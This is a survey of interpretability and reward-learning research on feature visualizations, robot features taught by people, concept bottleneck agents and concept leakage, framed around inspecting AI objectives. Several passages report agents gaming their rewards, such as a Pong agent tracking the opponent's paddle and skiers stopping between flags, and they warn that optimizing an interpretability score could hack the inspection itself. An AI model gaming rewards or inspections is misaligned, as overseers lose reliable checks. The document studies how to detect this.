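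The researchers tested 18 units with 50 crowdworkers in each of five conditions. Without reference images, participants were right 60 percent of the time, because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. Synthetic images raised this to 67 percent. Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch did as well, at 66 to 67 percent. Simply choosing the version in which the main object was less covered reached 63 percent without any information about the unit. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

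*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a measure that makes the two tasks easier to compare:

explanation utility = *P*(correct prediction | with explanation) − *P*(correct prediction | no explanation)

For synthetic images, this is about 30 points when people choose between two different photographs and 7 points when they choose between two versions of the same photograph with different parts covered. The synthetic images therefore helped people much more to recognize the kind of image that strongly activates a unit than to identify what in the image the unit responds to. An inspector looking for a shortcut needs to identify what the unit responds to. Synthetic images were supposed to be better at showing this, but the experiment found no sign that they were.

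The covering test is also limited because a large square cannot isolate a small feature and the two squares could overlap. Accuracy tended to rise when the two versions differed more in activation, and it varied widely between units. Participants did well on one unit that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern, but on most units their accuracy was close to chance or only somewhat above it. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so if a gate relied on a single inspector, the result would often change with a different inspector.

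### Newer networks and an automated score

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and newer networks might be easier to interpret. Larger networks have more units, so they might not need to pack several concepts into each one, and networks that classify images more as people do might use more human concepts. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by repeating the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on one million to 400 million images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

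None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. For every network, participants were right about 80 percent of the time with photographs as reference images, and synthetic images helped them less. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its synthetic images more helpful, though photographs still worked better. Participants who were confident after seeing photographs were right more often for almost all the networks, but with synthetic images this held for two networks at most.

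Such experiments are expensive. Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. For each test image, the program computes Δ, its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The probability that the program picks the right image is then

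*p* = *σ*(*α*(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ belongs to the strongly activating test image and Δ₋ to the weakly activating one, *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *α* is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks.

These scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human data limited the possible correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants did about as well on those units as the program had predicted.

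This let the researchers score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet was the most readable network. More accurate networks tended to be less readable, with a correlation of about −0.5. In one network tracked during training, readability peaked after the first pass through the data and then declined, perhaps because simple detectors for colors and shapes were replaced by more complex ones. An exploratory test found no systematic gain in readability from sparse autoencoders, although user studies of their features have addressed other questions.

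The program also shows that the task requires little understanding. It succeeds on the same units as people do by comparing images, without forming a hypothesis about what a unit detects. Even the units of an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because they responded to color. A high score means that the images at each extreme look alike, and an inspector could match them correctly without knowing which of their common properties matters. Training networks to raise the score could therefore lead to a form of reward hacking in the inspection itself. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that such networks may score well but remain hard to understand.

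Researchers still evaluate new visualization methods by asking how clear the pictures seem. For *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described sets of synthetic images for 100 sparse autoencoder features and rated them from 1 to 4. The new method received the highest ratings, but the raters did not have to predict what would activate a feature, so the ratings do not show whether the pictures would lead an inspector to correct conclusions.

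### What an extreme can guarantee

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examines what even a perfect visualization could guarantee. It treats a unit as a function *f* that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. An inspector then has to predict *f*(*x*) for some other image *x*.

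Someone who knows a unit's minimum and maximum activation can always guess the midpoint for a new image, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no way of reading the unit's feature visualization can guarantee a smaller error if all else she knows is that the unit belongs to a neural network. For every unit, there is another possible unit with exactly the same visualization for which her prediction will be off by at least half the range on some image. She cannot even be sure of telling whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

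A very simple version of the satisfaction detector shows why. Suppose it depends on only two quantities between 0 and 1, how warmly the customer thanks the agent (*t*) and how completely the fault is fixed (*r*):

*f* = *w* *t* + (1 − *w*) *r*, with 0 < *w* < 1

A grateful customer whose fault is gone gets the highest score, 1, and an ungrateful customer whose fault remains gets the lowest, 0, whatever the value of *w*. The visualization is therefore the same for every *w*. But a grateful customer whose fault remains scores 0.9 if *w* is 0.9 and 0.1 if *w* is 0.1. Inspectors who saw only the two extremes would have no grounds for approving one detector and rejecting the other.

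A guarantee is possible when the inspector already knows a lot about the unit. If *f* depends on a single quantity and its graph is a straight line, the two extremes determine it. With two or more quantities, the extremes do not determine even a linear function, as with the detector. If the inspector knows that activation changes only slowly from one image to another, she can at least tell which extreme an image is closer to. Nothing guarantees that units in ordinary networks have either of these properties.

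These worst-case results show that a misleading unit could exist, not that training tends to produce one, and the participants who scored 82 percent with synthetic images had clearly learned something about real units. The results also depend on the inspector seeing only the two extremes. A few conversations with gratitude but no repair, or repair but no gratitude, would reveal *w* if shown with their scores.

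Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested whether a real network processes synthetic images as it does natural ones. They used the final layer of Inception V1, where each unit corresponds to a known class. If the visualization for a class such as "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should also activate the earlier layers in much the same way as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where 1 matches two photographs of the same class and 0 matches photographs of different classes.

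The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many of the layers with low similarity, a synthetic cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of airplanes or pizzas were. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a synthetic image can have unusual colors and textures, but the mismatch extended into layers whose units respond to parts of objects. The synthetic image produced a high activation largely through different processing, so it is a doubtful guide to how the network recognizes real cats. This check has the same limits as the sanity checks for saliency maps.

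People with access to a network can also manipulate it so that its visualizations are misleading but its ordinary behavior is almost unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at dataset examples too.

### Between the extremes

Dataset examples have the same weakness if inspectors look only at the top ones. In the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, the strongly activating references and test images for each unit came from the 200 photographs, out of roughly a million, that activated it most. The researchers then repeated the task for two networks, keeping the same references but taking test images from the 99th percentile of activation. An image at that level activates a unit less strongly than about 10,000 other photographs do, but more strongly than the remaining 99%.

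Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. With photographs, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to interpret at the extremes were not reliably easy to interpret at lower activations. The activations tapered off smoothly from a single peak, with no sign of a separate group at the top. This is evidence against the objection that the harder test was unfair because units respond to one thing at the extreme and to something else below it.

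Real agents can reach only some outcomes and have to choose the best of those, so inspectors need to know more than the concept's maximum. An unregularized visualization would be the right thing to show them if the agent could bring about any outcome and the concept were its whole objective. Suppose the support agent cannot repair a certain fault but can easily charm the customer into thanking it. Whether it refers the customer to an engineer depends on *w*, which can't be read from the top conversations. Early in training, nearly all of the agent's drafts will also have middling scores, and the differences among them determine which habits it learns first.

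The test images in all of these experiments came from the same collection as the natural reference images, so the experiments did not test unfamiliar inputs. A different collection might have supplied different top examples. Participants also never had to judge whether a unit would be safe to optimize for.

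## Robot features taught by a person before the reward is learned

In the experiments with example images, people judged units of finished classifiers, and nothing depended on their answers. Some robot researchers involve a person earlier, before a new feature enters the reward. The person teaches the feature by moving the robot's arm, rather than approving one that a network found by itself. The robot then uses the feature to work out what the person wants.

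### A reward made of features

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. Its state *s* consists of the positions of its joints and of the objects around it. Many systems compute the reward for a state as a weighted sum:

*r*(*s*) = *θ* · *φ*(*s*) = *θ*₁*φ*₁(*s*) + … + *θ*ₙ*φ*ₙ(*s*)

Each *φ* is a feature, such as the hand's height above the table or the tilt of the cup, and its weight *θ* sets how much the feature raises or lowers the reward. Engineers usually write the features in advance, and the robot infers the weights from what people do. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes the standard method, which assumes that people are more likely to do things that score higher on their own reward. It uses Bayes' rule to find the weights that best explain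 their demonstrations, corrections and rankings. With only a few weights to find, the robot needs little data, but it can't learn preferences about anything the engineers left out.

Suppose the engineers included height and tilt as features but forgot the laptop. When the arm passes over the laptop, the laptop's owner pushes the arm 20 centimeters to the side, accidentally lowering the hand by 2 centimeters. The robot updates its weights according to how the features changed between its planned path and the corrected one. The height changed and the tilt did not, so the robot infers that she wants the cup lower. Next time, it carries the coffee over the laptop again, but lower.

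### From a push to a new feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, had the robot check for a missing feature before changing any weights. It compares the person's push *a* with *a*\*, the most efficient push that would have changed the known features in the same way, and computes its confidence that those features explain the push:

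*β* ∝ 1 / (‖*a*‖² − ‖*a*\*‖²)

In the example, a small push downward would have lowered the hand by 2 centimeters. The owner pushed much harder, and sideways, so the confidence is low. Earlier robots that detected this could only ignore the correction or stop. When the confidence falls below a threshold, this robot pauses and asks the person to teach it a feature.

She does so with feature traces. For the laptop, she places the hand directly above it, where the feature should be highest, and moves the hand away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from different heights and in different directions. She never has to give a number for any position, which people do unreliably. The robot assumes only that the feature falls steadily along each trace, and that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. (For features that don't fit this pattern,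 she can say that a trace starts or ends partway, for example at 30 percent.)

Every earlier state in a trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 465 comparisons. A small network *φ* learns to reproduce them. It turns its scores for two states into a probability that the first has more of the feature:

*P*(*s* ≻ *s*′) = exp *φ*(*s*) / (exp *φ*(*s*) + exp *φ*(*s*′))

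Training minimizes the loss

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*s* ≻ *s*′) − *λ* Σ [log *P*(*s* ≻ *s*′) + log *P*(*s*′ ≻ *s*)]

The first sum runs over the ordered pairs and spreads the scores out along each trace. The second sum runs over pairs of starting states and pairs of end states. It is smallest when both states in a pair have the same score, which puts separate traces on a common scale. Ten traces give thousands of ordered pairs but only 90 pairs of starting or end states, so the researchers set *λ* to 10.

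The robot adds the new feature to the reward with a weight of zero. It then uses the push that it couldn't explain to update the weight, and plans a new path. In a second version of the method, the robot starts with no features. The person teaches each one in turn, then demonstrates the whole task a few times so that the robot can learn the weights.

### Testing the feature where nobody taught it

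The traces cover a few paths through the space the arm can reach, but the robot will use the feature everywhere. Bobu and colleagues therefore tested the learned features on 10,000 random states within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They could measure the error because they had written down the formula for each feature they were trying to teach. For the laptop, this was

*φ*(*s*) = max(0.3 − *d*, 0)

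where *d* is the horizontal distance in meters between the hand and the laptop.

An expert taught six features on a real seven-joint robot arm: height above the table, tilt of the cup, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop placed somewhere new during the test, closeness to a person (with a wider margin in front than at the sides), and being above or between two objects. The features generally improved with more traces. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. With ten traces, the network learned the rough shape of the region around the two objects but not its details.

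The network also learned accidental correlations. When the hand moves away from the laptop, the elbow and wrist move too, and a few traces are not enough to determine which movement matters. Networks trained on the full description of the arm and its surroundings, which has 97 numbers, frequently picked up such correlations. The researchers cut the description to 36 numbers, but the features for the person and for the relocated laptop were still much worse than when the network received only positions. They therefore trained each feature in the main experiments on positions alone or on orientations alone. An automatic rule for choosing between the two was right about 85 percent of the time. For the two objects, the network did learn the details once it received only the positions of the hand and the objects.

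A person who gave ten careful traces would have had no way of knowing about such a shortcut, because she knows what she meant by each movement but not what the network learned from it. The network was trained on her traces, so its success in reproducing them is weak evidence of how it behaves in other states. An inspection gate would need the test on 10,000 states, but outside the laboratory there is no formula to test against, since a feature with a known formula would not need to be taught.

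### Twelve novices and their confidence

The user study came closer to having people inspect a feature. It ran online because of the pandemic. The 12 participants, all with technical backgrounds, used a cursor to drag a simulated arm. They first practiced on one feature. The researchers showed them a three-dimensional picture of it, with 10,000 points colored by the feature's value, and then a similar picture of what the robot had learned from their traces. They then taught the robot the table, laptop and person features, using ten traces for each, and saw the results only after finishing all three.

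These features had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of untrained networks. The difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant, though with 12 participants that doesn't show they were equally good. After seeing the pictures, participants tended to agree that the robot had learned the correct feature. Those who taught all three features better than average had been more certain of this even before they saw the pictures. Confidence was therefore some indication of how well participants had taught the features, whereas people's confidence in explanations of AI systems is often uninformative.

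The researchers did not include any faulty features for participants to reject, so the study can't show how often a person would have caught one. They also told participants which features to teach, whereas an owner who pushes a robot arm away from her laptop has to work out for herself what bothered her. She may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

### Against learning the reward directly

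The usual alternative is to train one network to compute the whole reward from demonstrations, which means the network must also learn the features. Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches in three tasks where the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The true reward ignored one of the known features and gave equal weight to the other and the missing one. The single network also received the known features, and it had more data to train on, because demonstrations averaged 61 states and traces averaged 31.

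With an expert teacher, the taught features gave a reward closer to the true one than the single network did at every amount of data. This held even when novices had taught the missing feature in the simulator and the single network had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. A demonstration shows only that a whole path was good, whereas a trace isolates one feature and includes bad states, such as the robot's hand directly above the laptop, that a good demonstration avoids.

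The advantage was less consistent when the robot started with no features. With expert teaching, taught features and the single network produced equally good paths when the reward depended only on height above the table, and taught features did better when it depended on two or three features. When the robot combined several features taught by novices, they gave no reliable advantage. This comparison was biased toward the single network, which again had expert data from the real arm. Even so, several features that each look acceptable can add up to a poor reward, and a gate that checks them one at a time would miss this.

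One measurement bears directly on safety under optimization. The researchers had a planner find the best path under each learned reward for 100 random pairs of start and goal, then scored those paths with the true reward. This is like reading the support agent's top-scoring drafts instead of a random sample, because the planner may choose a path through the one corner of the room where a feature is badly wrong. When a feature was missing, paths planned with expert-taught features scored closer to the ideal than those from the single network. The planner searched only the movements of one arm around a few fixed objects, so the result is weak evidence about an agent with more options.

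Bobu and colleagues leave the question of when to accept a learned feature to future work, but suggest two ways to decide. The robot could recompute its confidence to check whether the new feature explains the person's input. That would catch a useless feature but probably not a shortcut, because a feature that tracks the elbow may explain the push just as well. Or the robot could show the person a picture of the feature, or examples of the behavior it leads to, and let her decide. This second option is an inspection gate, and the examples would be more useful than the picture because they show what an optimizer does with the feature.

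A later review of more than 100 papers, *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), defines what such a gate would ideally measure. A robot's features match a person's if a simple linear formula can recover the person's features from the robot's in every situation, and if the robot has few features beyond those it needs. Nobody can observe a person's features directly, so the robot has to ask her about them, and the review concludes that better-structured features always require more human effort.

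### Explaining a finished reward

Inspectors could instead check the whole reward after the robot has learned it. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, propose a test in which the agent explains its reward in a particular situation and a person accepts or rejects the explanation. In their example, a self-driving car has learned from drivers who always stopped for people walking dogs. The drivers' behavior fits four rules the car may have learned: to stop for pedestrians and ignore dogs, to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, to stop for either, or to stop for any object, including a plastic bag. When asked about a person with a dog, the car reports its reward and each feature's contribution. If "dog" has a low weight, the inspector can predict that the car may not stop for a dog alone, even though she has never seen it meet one.

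If the person rejects the explanation, the car shows her explanations from two other rewards that fit the data, and she picks the one closer to what she meant. For a linear reward, one correct gradient from her would be enough to identify the reward, since it lists the weights. Choosing between random pairs takes more answers, but each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices rule out about 99 percent of the original set. A saliency map that omits the signs leaves up to 2ⁿ possible rewards for *n* features. In two of the five simulated test domains, such maps showed that lava and dogs mattered but not whether the agent should seek or avoid them.

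Every method in these experiments, including those without explanations, predicted preferences almost perfectly on its training data. An inspector who checked only those predictions would have approved every method. All the methods were less accurate in new situations. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations did not help because they contained nothing new, but feedback on explanations did, even though the explanations concerned familiar situations.

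This is progress on a problem that example images could not solve, since one gradient would show how much weight the linear satisfaction detector puts on gratitude. However, a nonlinear reward would need more than one gradient, and the scheme assumes that people's feedback is accurate, which the simulations did not test. It also checks only the weights, not whether each feature matches its name. If the car's "dog" feature actually responds to leashes, the explanation will show a reassuring weight on "dog" even though the car will not stop for a stray dog without a leash.

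### How much of a reward people can take in

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT studied whether people understand explanations of a reward. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), they argued that a person who can see the gaps in a robot's idea of the reward can teach the robot more efficiently. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many kinds of explanation for rewards of different complexity. People's workload rose and their understanding fell as the number of features grew. Describing the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving all or nearly all of the information increased the workload. Abstractions, which summarize the reward, supported understanding better than the other indirect methods and lowered the workload when the reward was complex.

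An inspector who reads a summary relies on someone else's choice of what to leave out. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman found that the choice of abstraction has to suit the domain and the user. She also found that agreement between a person's reward and an agent's has two components: how similar their features and weights are, and how similarly the person and agent would act. Inspecting features addresses the first directly and the second only indirectly. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) come closer to the second with a score that compares a person's ranking of several courses of behavior with the reward function's ranking. The score can reveal that a reward is wrong even when no one knows which feature is causing the problem.

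### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

As with the saliency maps of game rewards, a learned reward can look wrong only because it differs from the true one in ways that do not affect behavior. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, remove some of these harmless differences before anyone looks. They replace the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ with

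*r*′ = *r* + *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount on later rewards and *Φ* gives each state any number at all. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for the one belonging to the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The best behavior therefore stays the same, whatever the rules of the environment. The software searches for the *Φ* that makes *r*′ easiest to read, either by bringing most rewards close to zero or by making them change smoothly over time.

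In a 10-by-10 grid, the original reward was 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere. Jenner and Gleave disguised it by adding terms of this kind, including random ones, and the method recovered something close to the original. It worked less well on rewards that networks had learned from demonstrations or comparisons in the same grid, which remained noisy and hard to read. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the learned rewards became much simpler but kept some noise. They conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in what the networks learned, because the method had cleaned up disguised versions of the true reward.

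Simplifying the reward makes an odd-looking plot more informative to an inspector, since fewer of the oddities are harmless. A reward whose plot looks clean may still be unsafe. The researchers could plot every possible move in the small grid, but for the car they plotted rewards only along an expert's drives, and an agent that optimizes the reward may go elsewhere. Two rewards with the same best behavior can also differ in how easily an agent learns from them, so training may produce different agents. Nobody has measured whether people judge the simplified plots more accurately.

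### Asking about a feature in words

Recent robots can name a feature and ask about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from demonstrations in which a person may have neglected something she cares about. While she concentrates on keeping the cup upright, her distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. They model the probability of a path *τ* as

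*P*(*τ*) ∝ exp(Σ *βᵢθᵢφᵢ*(*τ*))

where *θᵢ* is how much feature *i* matters to her and *βᵢ* is how much attention she paid to it. Only the product affects what she does, so the demonstrations cannot distinguish a feature she doesn't care about from one she forgot. The robot looks for features that vary as much as they would if she had ignored them. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

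In a test on a real robot arm, twelve people gave new demonstrations after hearing the uncertain feature named, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, or with no guidance. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths. Watching the robot lowered it by 0.016, and no guidance lowered it by 0.018. Much of the gain came from giving the new demonstrations more weight on the named feature, which the person was attending to, and less on the others. Without this weighting, naming the feature also lowered the learned reward.

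People who watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had neglected. When an inspection relies on showing behavior, the inspector may therefore see that something is wrong but blame the wrong concept. Five of the 12 participants still preferred watching, the same number as preferred hearing the feature named. One said that seeing the robot's path made its flaws easier to identify.

In this study the robot always named the right feature, and the researchers had told participants in advance that all four task features mattered. The study therefore did not test whether people would object to a wrong suggestion. In the simulations that included irrelevant objects, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 decided which features were worth considering. It had to keep only those whose neglect would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome for a typical person. Such a filter could remove a person's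 unusual concern before the robot asks her about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first name the features it is unsure of and ask the person whether they matter.

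## A Pong-playing agent built from named concepts

People can object to a feature once it has a name. Most agents that learn to play video games have no named features, because a single network turns the picture on the screen into a move. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents with a concept bottleneck, which makes every move depend on named concepts. In Pong, this helped them discover a shortcut that nobody had reported before.

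In Pong, two paddles move up and down to hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Standard agents averaged 16.4 on a scale from −21 to 21, compared with 14.6 for people and −20.7 for random moves. Saliency maps of the agents' decisions marked the ball and both paddles, as expected for a competent player. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play, even though the opponent kept playing and the ball stayed visible.

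The agents had learned to follow the opponent instead of the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to match the ball's height, with a small delay, and the correlation between the two heights was 0.996 over 100,000 frames. An agent that copies the opponent is therefore nearly always in front of the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle easier to track. The saliency maps marked the opponent's paddle, but a good player would also watch it to aim past it, so the maps gave no reason for suspicion.

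### From the screen to a rule

The new agents are called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. They process the screen *s* in stages, which Delfosse and colleagues write as

*s* → *Ω* → *Γ* → *a*

First, a program lists the objects on the screen and each one's type, position, previous position, size, color and orientation. Fixed formulas chosen by people then turn these into relations, such as the vertical distance between the ball and the player. Finally, a small neural network learns by trial and error which move to make, and software converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the relations. In a skiing game, for instance, one branch ends in "right" when the skier's horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

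In Pong, anyone who followed the questions behind a move could see that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The researchers then studied how the opponent moves, and hid the opponent to confirm that the agent relied on it. The SCoBots had learned the same shortcut as the standard agents and failed in the same way, so the bottleneck had not prevented the mistake, though it let people see it.

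The researchers removed the shortcut by deleting the opponent's paddle from the list of objects and training again. The new agents averaged 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots with the full list, and could also play when the opponent was hidden. These agents won with steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching. The difference of 0.3 is much smaller than the variation in the scores, so scores in the ordinary game did not show whether agents used the shortcut.

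The researchers edited agents for other games too, with mixed results.

| Game | Standard agent | SCoBot before editing | SCoBot after editing | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

In Boxing, the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant, including each boxer's speed and previous position, and the score fell by more than a quarter. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. They added a reward for progress toward the joey, and the agents then completed the level.

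In the game Skiing, a well-understood concept still made a bad objective. The game rewards skiers for passing between pairs of flags, but only at the end of a run, so agents have trouble learning what earned the points. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed. Inspecting the concept "distance to the flag" would have revealed nothing wrong, because it meant exactly what its name suggests.

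Pong was an easy case for inspectors in other ways. The software read the objects' positions from the game's memory, so the label "opponent's paddle" could only refer to that paddle. The inspectors had designed the system, and nobody measured how often other people would have found the shortcut. Pong's reward was also correct, so a low score revealed the failure once the paddle was hidden. If the flawed concept had been part of the reward, the agent could have kept scoring well while it failed.

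Outside such games, an agent has to learn to recognize its concepts. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to do this from images, requesting labels mainly where several copies of the concept network disagreed. Pong took 5,000 labels for seven concepts, whereas an earlier method used 1 million to 15 million labels per game. The agents earned nearly the maximum reward, although in Pong they recognized the concepts less accurately than agents with unlimited labels. The labels came from the games' own data, which stood in for a perfect human annotator. Labeling concepts is therefore practical, at least in simple games, but a network trained on those labels can encode more information in a concept's score than the concept's name suggests.

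### When a score carries more than its name

In a typical concept bottleneck for images, one network gives each concept a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a second network uses the scores to choose an answer. Suppose the task is to tell crows from grackles in photographs where all the birds have black wings. The first network gives every crow 0.95 for "black wings" and every grackle 0.85. An inspector who rounds these scores finds that they are all correct. Yet the second network can identify every bird by checking whether its score is above 0.9, even though wing color can't distinguish the two species.

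Researchers call this concept leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it with mutual information *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If *c* is the true concept, *ĉ* its score and *y* the answer, the score leaks information about the answer when

*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) > *I*(*c*; *y*)

In the example, wing color gives 0 bits of information about the species, while the score gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the species. A score can also leak information about other concepts on the list.

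Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. Each model could use only one of ten medical concepts. When the model's two networks trained together, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50 grades, depending on the concept. Models that received the concept's true value had larger errors, between 0.59 and 0.80, so the first network's scores must have carried information besides the concept. When the second network learned from true concept values instead of scores, the errors were between 0.58 and 0.79, about what is possible using the concept alone.

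They also drew saliency maps for bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg color" did not highlight the leg. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) attributes this partly to the dataset, which gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, whether or not the part is visible. A network could predict these labels by first recognizing the species and then inferring its wing color, while an inspector would assume that it used the wing color to recognize the species.

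Leakage can occur even if the first network is not trained on the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using images that contained neither. A second network then used the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. Because the correct answer for both concepts was always "no", the second network should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it reached 69 percent. The score for "four" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it sorts the remaining digits partly by shape, which helps to predict whether they are odd.

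The problem is worse when the list lacks a concept that matters. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck had scores for only two of them. Anyone who knew just those two facts would have to guess whenever one was true and the other false. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the true values of the two facts reached 0.875, while the model reached 0.999 because its two scores also encoded the third fact.

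Parisini and colleagues describe how this could harm a patient. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may encode the spread in its score for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread.

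### Rounding the scores, or accepting the leak

Mahinpei and colleagues tested two remedies, and both failed. They gave the bottleneck a spare score for the missing fact, but the score did not reliably capture that fact. They also tried a method that removes correlations between scores, but information still leaked because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 works better, since the second network then receives the same scores for crows and grackles. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on data whose concepts had no bearing on the answer. Unrounded scores gave high accuracy, and rounding lowered it to nearly 50 percent, where it should be. Parisini and colleagues consider a model free of leakage if it rounds its scores and its two networks are trained separately. But Mahinpei and colleagues found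 that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about an image, so a long list of rounded concepts may still allow shortcuts.

Rounding lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). With 22 bird concepts instead of the usual 112, a model without leakage named the species correctly 47.6 percent of the time. A model that could also use 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3 percent and recognized the named concepts about equally well. Such models often fail to improve when people correct their concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga substituted the true concept values during training and penalized any remaining errors, and the model then improved with corrections. For each species, about four of the model's five largest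 weights were on the same concepts as in the model without leakage.

This trade-off works well for a classifier whose users correct it case by case, but poorly for an objective. The unnamed numbers raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, so they strongly affect the answers even if the largest weights belong to named concepts. Inspectors cannot approve or reject these numbers, and an agent that trains on the output could raise it through them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts and unfamiliar conditions are legitimate safety concerns.

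### Right answers from the wrong concepts

In Pong, the concepts matched their names, but the agent relied on the wrong one. A model can also follow the right rule while its concepts don't match their names. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies this failure, called a reasoning shortcut, in models where people write the rules and a network learns the concepts, usually from examples labeled only with the final answer.

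Suppose the rule for a self-driving car is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian will always make the right decision. If engineers reuse it in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians.

Such shortcuts can be counted. Let *g* be the real situation and *α*(*g*) the concepts that the network reports. The network gets every answer right if

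rule(*α*(*g*)) = rule(*g*) for every *g* in the training data

With two concepts, pedestrian and red light, there are four situations. When neither is present, the network has to report "neither". In each of the other three, it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, since all of these mean "stop". That gives 3³ = 27 ways to get every answer right, and only one of them reports the concepts correctly. More examples of the same kind can't rule out the other 26.

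In practice, networks often learn these shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of model to add two handwritten digits, with every combination of digits in the training data. Among the runs that learned to add well, between 83 and 100 percent had learned the wrong digits. When the researchers made the models read each digit separately, none learned the wrong digits. The equivalent restriction in the car example would let the pedestrian report depend only on pedestrians and the light report only on lights, leaving only the correct solution. But in street photographs, separating pedestrians from lights is much of what the network has to learn.

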